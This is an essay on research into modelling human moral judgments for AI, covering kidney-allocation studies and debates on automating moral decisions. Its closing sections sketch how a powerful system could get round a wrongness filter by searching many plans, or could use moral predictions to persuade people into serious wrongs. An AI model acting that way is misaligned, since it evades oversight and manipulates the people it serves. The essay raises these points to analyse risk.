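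### What people say when they explain their choices

Researchers can also ask people for their reasons. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the American public. Each person said which facts about patients should count, and then explained which patient they chose in each of three pairs. The researchers took two of the pairs, the first two in the table above, from the stability study because many people there had changed their answers to them. They added past crimes to the descriptions.

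Half of the participants didn't treat every feature as a simple scale. One thought the suffering was enormous whether one child or two lost a parent, and so considered only whether a patient had dependents, not how many. The interviewers had said that people on dialysis live another 5 to 10 years on average, and several participants gave weight to waiting time only once it reached that range.

People also had different reasons for counting the same feature. Some thought a heavy drinker might not look after a new kidney, while others thought he should bear the consequences if he had known the risk. These reasons lead to different verdicts on a patient who has given up drinking for good, because only the second still applies. The kidney study described only a patient's drinking before diagnosis, and it used a single weight for drinking that combined both reasons.

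On the second pair, one participant chose patient B because he would live longer. Another thought the advantages and disadvantages cancelled out, and chose patient A because he had waited longer. Others gave each patient points and compared the totals. Many participants said assigning weights to features best described what they did, but they could say only which features mattered more, not by how much.

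The interviews reveal differences that a survey of forced choices would miss, but people's explanations aren't always reliable. One participant gave more weight to waiting time in the second pair than in the first, and explained that the patients in the second pair were closer in number of dependents and years of life gained. But the difference in years was 5 in the first pair and 10 in the second, and the difference in dependents was one in both. Many participants also confused how they had decided with what they would recommend as a policy. The study had only 20 participants, so it can show that these ways of reasoning exist, but not how common they are.

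### Where adding up points goes wrong

Most programs that learn moral preferences use an additive model, like the kidney study's attribute-based one, with a fixed weight for each feature. One participant in the interviews reasoned differently. She, or he, put years of life first and looked at dependents only when the years were close. Suppose that "close" means a difference of less than five years, and that the patient with more dependents then gets the kidney. Take three patients:

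| Patient | Years gained | Dependents |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 20 | 0 |
| Ben | 17 | 1 |
| Cal | 14 | 2 |

Ann and Ben are only three years apart, so this person chooses Ben over Ann. Ben and Cal are also three years apart, so they choose Cal over Ben. But Ann and Cal are six years apart, so they choose Ann over Cal.

If an additive model counts each dependent as worth *b* years, it chooses Ben over Ann only when 17 + *b* is greater than 20, so *b* must be more than 3. Choosing Cal over Ben also requires *b* to be more than 3. But the model chooses Ann over Cal only when 20 is greater than 14 + 2*b*, so *b* must be less than 3. No value of *b* gives all three answers, because the model counts a dependent as the same number of years in every choice, while the person lets dependents decide two of the choices and ignores them in the other.

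A more complicated formula would also fail if it gave each patient a single score, because scores can't produce a circle like this one. To predict this person's choices, a program would have to evaluate both patients together.

Other departures from the additive model are easier to fix. If someone cares only about whether a patient has any dependents, the designer can replace the number with yes or no. Some participants in the interviews counted child dependents only when the patient was young, which a designer could handle with an extra weight for patients who are young and have children. But designers can include such rules only if they know about them. The kidney study gave each attribute only two values, so it avoided the first kind of problem, but its additive version would have missed any interaction between attributes.

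Philosophers have found similar problems with adding up moral considerations. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) cite Shelly Kagan, who argued in "The Additive Fallacy" (1988) that the weight of one feature can depend on the others. A promise, for instance, usually counts in favour of an act, but not if the promise was to commit murder. So an additive model may be wrong about morality as well as about psychology.

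A machine should not necessarily copy every rule that people use. If Ann, Ben and Cal all need the same kidney, the rule about close years gives no answer, because each of them loses to one of the others. Someone who saw this might well change the rule. An additive model would then have mispredicted her original choices but come closer to what she wanted on reflection. The interview study calls for models that capture people's considered rules and leave out the noise, but it is hard to tell a considered rule from a shortcut that someone took to make a painful choice easier.

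They also doubt that other common models would solve the problem. A program made of if-then rules can represent thresholds, but it might need too many rules to be practical, and different ones for each person. A neural network might predict people's choices without reasoning as they do, and nobody could easily check how it had decided.

Simpler descriptions may often be good enough for prediction alone. In the larger study by Boerstler and colleagues, random forests, which combine many decision trees, predicted people's choices with 89 per cent accuracy on average. Adding the patients' actual feature values to a model that used only the differences between them hardly improved the fit. However, most of the patient pairs were random, and an error that is rare among random pairs could be common among hard ones.

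### Can a program choose better questions?

Active learning chooses each question based on a person's earlier answers, to reduce the number of pairs each person has to judge. Suppose a person's answers so far show that she values one dependent at between 2 and 6 years of life. The program can then ask her to choose between a patient with one dependent and a patient with none who would gain 4 more years. Either answer halves the range, whereas a random question might add no information.

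A wrong answer can send the search into the wrong half, and later questions then build on the mistake. The most useful questions are close calls, which people answer least consistently. In a 2024 paper, Keswani and colleagues used simulated people to test how much this matters. They compared two kinds of active learning with random questions, asking up to 50 questions about patients with 3 to 15 features.

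In one test, the simulated people changed their weights partway through. With five features, the better of the two active methods often recovered and overtook random questions. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both active methods often did no better than random questions, and sometimes did worse. In another test, the simulated people used if-then rules while the program assumed an additive model, and active learning lost most or all of its advantage over random questions.

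The better active learning method still beat random questions when the simulated people made more mistakes on close calls, but usually didn't when their weights varied from one question to the next. The stability study suggests that real people do both, since they changed their answers most on close calls and also seemed to change their way of deciding between sessions. Whether active learning is worth using depends on which problem is larger, and simulations can't show that.

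Keswani and colleagues suggest remedies such as giving less weight to a person's early answers and letting the model include interactions between features. Most of these remedies require researchers to know in advance how people will depart from the standard assumptions.

### Would repetition or reflection help?

The simplest remedy for unstable answers is to ask several times and take the most common one. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) proposes sampling people's kidney preferences repeatedly over time, to capture deeply held views instead of fleeting judgments. Repetition works well for people whose answers are already fairly consistent. If someone chooses patient A 86 per cent of the time, and her answers are independent, the majority of five answers will favour A about 98 per cent of the time. But if she chooses A only 60 per cent of the time,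 the figure is about 68 per cent, and she may not have an underlying preference to find.

Repetition is also a lot to ask of people. In the larger stability study, only 29 of the 82 recruits gave all 600 answers, and the researchers left out 30 people who gave fewer than 300. Those who stay may be more patient or more careful than those who leave. If every session uses the same wording, repetition also won't remove a framing effect, because the wording biases the answers in the same direction each time.

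Researchers can instead combine many people's answers. This should reduce the effect of passing moods, but it doesn't help with a program meant to represent one person, such as an adviser that follows a doctor's own values. Boerstler and colleagues add that instability makes narrow results, such as the 52.9 per cent for patient A in the second pair, hard to trust. But with only 52 people, that result would have been uncertain even if nobody had changed their mind.

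Another approach is to let people think and talk before they answer. In the interviews, 4 of the 20 participants changed their minds about whether a feature mattered. One first said that working hours shouldn't count, but began to treat them as a sign of quality of life while comparing two patients. This change could be an improvement, because the participant had found a reason to care about working hours, or a mistake, because a patient who can't work may still enjoy life.

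The case for reflection therefore needs better evidence. People in the stability study took longer over their unusual answers, but hard questions take longer anyway, so this doesn't show that thinking made their answers less stable. The interviewers spoke to each participant only once, so they couldn't tell whether the new opinions lasted. A better test would be to ask people the same questions before and after a discussion, and again some weeks later with different wording. If the answers after discussion changed less over time and depended less on the wording, researchers would have a good reason to train a program on them instead of on first reactions.

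## Should machines make moral decisions at all?

Even if a program predicted people's moral judgments perfectly, it would not follow that it should make moral decisions. Freedman and colleagues give three reasons for letting machines make some of them. A self-driving car may have only a split second to choose whom to hit, which is too little time to consult a person. A single online advertisement matters too little to consult a person about, although millions of them together may matter a great deal. In a kidney exchange, the moral choice is hard to separate from a computation that people cannot do themselves.

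In *Why should we ever automate moral decision making?* (2023), Conitzer extended the list to seven reasons and discussed the risks of each. He argues that such reasons may lead people to automate moral decisions whether or not the benefits outweigh the risks, and he doesn't claim that they do in any of his examples.

### Does a fast decision need a moral machine?

In Conitzer's version of the car case, an accident happens just ahead. The car can brake hard, at some risk to the people inside, or swerve and perhaps hit a car in the next lane. Giving control back to the person in the driver's seat would not help much, because he hasn't been following the traffic. At 30 metres per second, the car covers 60 metres in the two seconds he might need to look up.

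So the machine has to choose, but people can settle much of the moral question beforehand. Suppose braking has a 10 per cent chance of seriously injuring the car's only occupant, and swerving has a 6 per cent chance of seriously injuring the driver alongside. If both injuries count equally, the car should swerve. If an injury to an outsider counts double, because she never agreed to ride in a self-driving car, the 6 becomes 12 and the car should brake. Only the machine can estimate the chances of injury in time, but a legislature could spend years debating how to weight the injuries before any car has to choose.

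In *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics*, Cave, Nyrup and colleagues (2018) try to identify the limits of rules made in advance. A cash machine behaves acceptably because its designers restrict whom it pays and how much. A factory system that must stop whenever a person walks in has to solve a hard recognition problem, but not a moral one. On this account, machines need to reason about ethics only when people can neither write a complete rule nor list the situations in advance. A self-driving car on a public road is closer to this case. It may detect an object that is either a child or a plastic bag, while a police officer is waving traffic onto the pavement where the object is lying.

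These decisions also happen too fast for anyone to check them for mistakes before they take effect, so Conitzer sees no inherent limit on how bad the consequences could be. He mentions that someone might conclude we shouldn't have self-driving cars at all, but leaves that debate aside.

### Advertisements and kidneys

Conitzer's example of scale is deciding whether to show someone a potentially sensitive advertisement, such as one for a casino. The best decision depends on detailed facts about the user. If a company showed 10 million such advertisements a day and a person spent ten seconds deciding on each, it would need about 3,500 people working eight hours a day.

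But nothing forces the company to show casino advertisements. It could drop them, which would take one decision by one person. The argument from scale applies only after somebody has decided to do something on a scale that nobody can supervise. Cost is often a reason for that decision, and Conitzer lists it separately. He imagines a government health hotline whose callers would be better off talking to a trained person. The government uses AI to save money, and the program then has to choose which callers get one of the few people available.

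Conitzer suggests that people review a sample of the decisions, and a larger sample when each decision matters more. This would catch common mistakes but not rare ones. If one advertisement in 10,000 does serious harm, the company in the example causes 1,000 such harms a day, yet a random sample of 1,000 advertisements has about a 90 per cent chance of containing none of the harmful ones.

Kidney exchange is the best example of a computation that people can't do. If a pool contains 30 separate ties, each between two equally large sets of transplants, there are more than a billion ways to break them all. Conitzer considers letting a committee pick from a shortlist, but a program would have to draw up the shortlist, and without moral criteria the program might leave out the best option.

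A committee can instead set the priorities first, as in the UNOS exchange, and let the program find matches that satisfy them. Cave and colleagues describe a machine that estimates a patient's blood sugar from video and offers insulin when the estimate reaches a set level. They say the machine solves a hard factual problem and a trivial ethical one. The kidney study's program does much the same once it has the survey scores, although its hard problem is mathematical.

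Freedman and colleagues also mention bail decisions under this heading. That example is weaker, because a program can estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime and leave a judge to weigh that risk against the defendant's freedom.

### When people might decide worse

Some of Conitzer's other reasons concern human weaknesses. A person who matches kidney donors with patients may be biased or take a bribe. Nobody can bribe a program, and auditors can test it on as many invented cases as they like. But favouritism can return if staff can overrule the program whenever they want, and its mistakes will stand if they can never do so. Conitzer suggests allowing them to overrule it only by a large majority.

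People also judge badly when they are drunk or tired. Conitzer imagines a program that holds back unwise emails sent late at night. One such email warns a friend to stay away from a man she has just met. The sender may regret it in the morning but may also be right about the man, so the program has to weigh the sender's embarrassment against the friend's safety.

In medicine, a program may predict the effects of a new drug better than its makers can, but be unable to explain its predictions. Conitzer thinks the risks are significantly higher in such cases, because people can't review a decision if they don't understand the reasons for it.

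All these arguments depend on how much worse people would do at making the same decisions. Conitzer sets aside the risks of human decisions, so his paper describes what to worry about in a machine but doesn't explain when a machine would be preferable to a person.

### What made people accept machine decisions?

The Duke team also surveyed the public about decisions such as guiding military drones and assigning donated kidneys. The early results appear in the 2016 progress note that Kumar published. People's preferences seemed to depend mainly on how well they thought humans and computers could handle complicated tasks, and less on concerns about fairness or harm. Most participants preferred a computer for some tasks, such as calculating insurance premiums or setting a car's distance from the one in front. These tasks may have been more familiar, and participants who had heard more about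 computers making a certain kind of decision may also have been more willing to accept it.

These findings were very preliminary. The note gives no sample size, percentages or questions, and the team had not yet tested whether telling people more about what computers can do would change their minds. People who already like computers may also rate them as more capable, so the belief in their ability may not explain the preference.

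The contrast between capability and morality may also be misleading. In *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (2021), Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg observe that many people are horrified by the idea of AI deciding who lives and dies, but don't object in the same way to AI diagnosing diseases. They consider one explanation, that AI can't know what it is like to be a patient fighting to stay alive, which is both a doubt about what AI can do and a moral concern.

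The team suggested that a program able to predict people's preferences could use them to decide whether it should make a given decision. But if people's acceptance of machine decisions depends on familiarity, such a program would take over the decisions people were used to machines making, whether or not it made them well.

### Would safe machines be enough?

*Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (van Wynsberghe and Robbins, 2018) rejects the common arguments for building moral machines, including the claim that they would win public trust. People accept phones that track their location, the paper argues, but that doesn't make the tracking acceptable. The paper also raises concerns about the money going into the field from donors such as Elon Musk, who also helped to fund the Duke grant.

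They distinguish between being in a morally charged situation and having a moral role. A therapy dog in a care home could hurt someone, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Their example from AI is Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls and looks for signs of a heart attack in the caller's speech and breathing. Lives depend on Corti, but the operator makes the decision and remains responsible for it.

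Van Wynsberghe and Robbins think dangerous machines call for ordinary safety measures, such as the sensor on a lift door or the guard on a lawnmower. If a machine is too complex to predict, people can restrict where they use it. Nobody could predict the moves of AlphaGo, Google's Go-playing program, but they harmed no one because it only played Go. In a reply, Fossa, Neely and colleagues (2019) distinguish "implicitly ethical" machines, which designers build to avoid unethical consequences, from "explicitly ethical" ones, which they build to behave ethically. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins in effect want only the implicit kind.

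A lift sensor works because stopping the door is nearly always safe. A car that stops in fast traffic may injure someone, so its designer still has to decide whose risk matters more. A kidney exchange has no safe default either, because any set of matches may leave some patients without a kidney, and making no matches leaves every patient without one.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could accept both systems if we called them machines that apply priorities people have chosen. The name matters because it affects whom we blame. If a hospital says that its "moral AI" put a patient last, the committee that approved the weights may never have to answer the patient's complaint.

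They also doubt that anyone could show a machine to be a better moral reasoner than people, since there is no agreed standard to judge it by. This is a serious problem for large claims about moral machines. They object to the idea that building such machines would teach us about human morality, arguing that ethical theories have little to do with how people reason. This objection is less relevant to the Duke project, because the team studied people's answers directly. They propose a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly reason about ethics, which would allow academic research to continue.

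Cave and colleagues are less hostile. They find good initial reasons for building machines that reason about ethics, but think these are sufficient only if people can manage the risks. One risk is that a small flaw becomes serious when many machines share it. A driver who misjudges cyclists endangers those on her route, but the same flaw in a car maker's program endangers cyclists wherever the car is sold.

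Another risk is that people lose the ability to judge for themselves. Hospital staff who let a robot decide when to press a patient to take his medicine may never learn to make that decision well. They will still have to decide the cases the robot can't handle, which are likely to be the hardest. This also weakens Conitzer's remedy of human review, because reviewers need the skill that automation may erode.

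### An adviser for the surgeon at 3 a.m.

A program could also advise people and leave the decision to them. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg describe a kidney surgeon who was woken at 3 a.m. because a donor had died in a car crash. He had a few minutes to choose which of his patients would get the kidney. He was groggy, had no time to read their charts, and presumably liked some patients more than others.

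Under their proposal, the surgeon would judge hundreds of conflicts between patients in calmer conditions, and a program would learn to predict his choices. Researchers would then correct the program so that it predicted what he would say if he were informed, clear-headed and impartial. At 3 a.m. he would form his own view and compare it with the program's. He would have more confidence in his view if the two matched, and a reason to think again or ask others if they didn't.

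The standard comes from ideal observer theory in moral philosophy, in which acts are judged by how a fully informed, rational and impartial observer would react to them. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg treat that reaction as evidence that an act is wrong, not as what makes it wrong.

They suggest a different correction for each source of error:

- To measure ignorance, researchers could give some participants more information about the same patients and see how their answers change. The idea comes from the American judge Thurgood Marshall, who believed that people would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it.
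- To detect confusion, researchers could describe patients by three, six or nine features. If someone gives a feature great weight only in the longest descriptions, the amount of detail may have overwhelmed her.
- To correct for any bias that remains once they have left out race, researchers could check whether black and white patients who are otherwise alike have the same chance of a kidney.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg had not tested all these methods, and they expect some bias to remain.

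How much the surgeon can learn from the program depends on how often each of them is wrong. Suppose that, when tired, he departs from his own considered view in 20 per cent of choices between two patients, the program mispredicts that view in 10 per cent, and their errors are independent. He is then right about 97 per cent of the time when they agree, and wrong about 69 per cent of the time when they disagree. If the program were also wrong in 20 per cent of cases, each would be equally likely to be wrong when they disagreed. Programs are probably least accurate on close choices, where he most needs help.

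The surgeon and the program may also make the same errors. If the surgeon has always underestimated how well older patients do after a transplant, his calm answers contain the same mistake, and the program's agreement will only reassure him. The proposal depends heavily on the corrections meant to prevent this.

Someone has to say what counts as a bias. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want to use people's own standards, and in their team's early surveys the vast majority agreed that race, gender, religion and wealth shouldn't affect who gets a kidney. But people disagreed about mental health, criminal records and dependents. A surgeon who favours parents of young children may be showing partiality or acting on a moral view, and we can't tell which from his choices alone.

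An adviser can also weaken human judgment. Cave and colleagues compare such help to satellite navigation, which hides a driver's poor sense of direction until the system fails. The surgeon might defer to the program, as people sometimes do with AI advice. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg insist that the doctor still has to decide, but at 3 a.m. he has little time to reflect and may have no colleague to ask.

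They would extend the method to public policy under the name "artificial improved democracy". Researchers would survey the public, model its moral views and correct the models for ignorance, confusion and partiality. They admit that basing policy on such idealised views would be controversial. A surgeon can reject a prediction of what he would think on reflection, but members of the public might be unable to reject a prediction about them before a hospital acted on it.

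### What does the project offer on the safety of powerful AI?

According to Kumar, Conitzer set rogue AI aside in 2016 because he thought it would not be a viable threat for a long time. He expected AI as flexible as a human mind to be perhaps decades away, but thought it sensible to start considering rules for such AI.

Conitzer's 2023 paper is about automated decisions, but its account of risk also applies to AI that escapes human control. He expects the risk to stay limited where people can review a machine's decisions, and to grow where they can't understand its reasons or can't act in time. A very powerful system could be too hard to understand and too fast for people to act in time. He also warns against assuming that people can always step in effectively.

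The team considered one catastrophe, in which a computer kills everyone to minimise harm. A model of people's moral judgments could help here, because almost any group of participants would condemn the plan. The project therefore offers a way to find out what people would object to, in more detail than a designer could write down. Language models have since learned much of this from ordinary text, but a system that can predict people's objections to a plan may still carry it out.

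### The gap between judging and acting

In 2016, Conitzer said that once researchers could predict people's moral decisions very well, they could have a computer program make those decisions. This is true of the kidney program, because its only purpose in breaking ties is to follow people's preferences.

Most AI systems have other aims, however. Cave and colleagues point out that the ability to reason about morality doesn't guarantee good decisions, "as humans so often demonstrate". Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg say their program need not endorse or even understand the judgments it predicts. That may be acceptable in an adviser, but a machine that acts on its own needs something to connect its predictions to its choices.

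Suppose a program chooses the action *a* that maximises

*R(a)* − *k* × *W(a)*

where *R(a)* is the reward for doing its task, *W(a)* is how wrong it predicts people would find the action, and *k* is how much that counts. If *k* is zero, the program can predict people's judgments perfectly without their affecting what it does. If *k* is small, a large enough reward outweighs any wrong. If someone makes *k* negative, the program favours the acts that people condemn most, and its accurate predictions help it find them. Cave and colleagues raise a similar worry, that the techniques for giving machines moral reasoning may themselves be easy to corrupt.

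A designer could instead forbid every action whose predicted wrongness is above some limit, but then the program's rare errors matter. Suppose it mistakenly approves one in every 1,000 wrongful plans, which would be an excellent test result. A system that searches through 10,000 wrongful plans will find about ten that pass, and if those plans earn the highest rewards, it will choose one of them. A more powerful system can search more plans and so find more of these errors. The kidney program avoids this problem because it scores only eight types of patient, and anyone can check all eight scores.

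Better moral predictions could make a dangerous system harder to stop. Cave and colleagues warn that machines able to give convincing ethical explanations could persuade people to accept serious wrongs. A program that can predict which excuses people will accept would be well equipped to do this.
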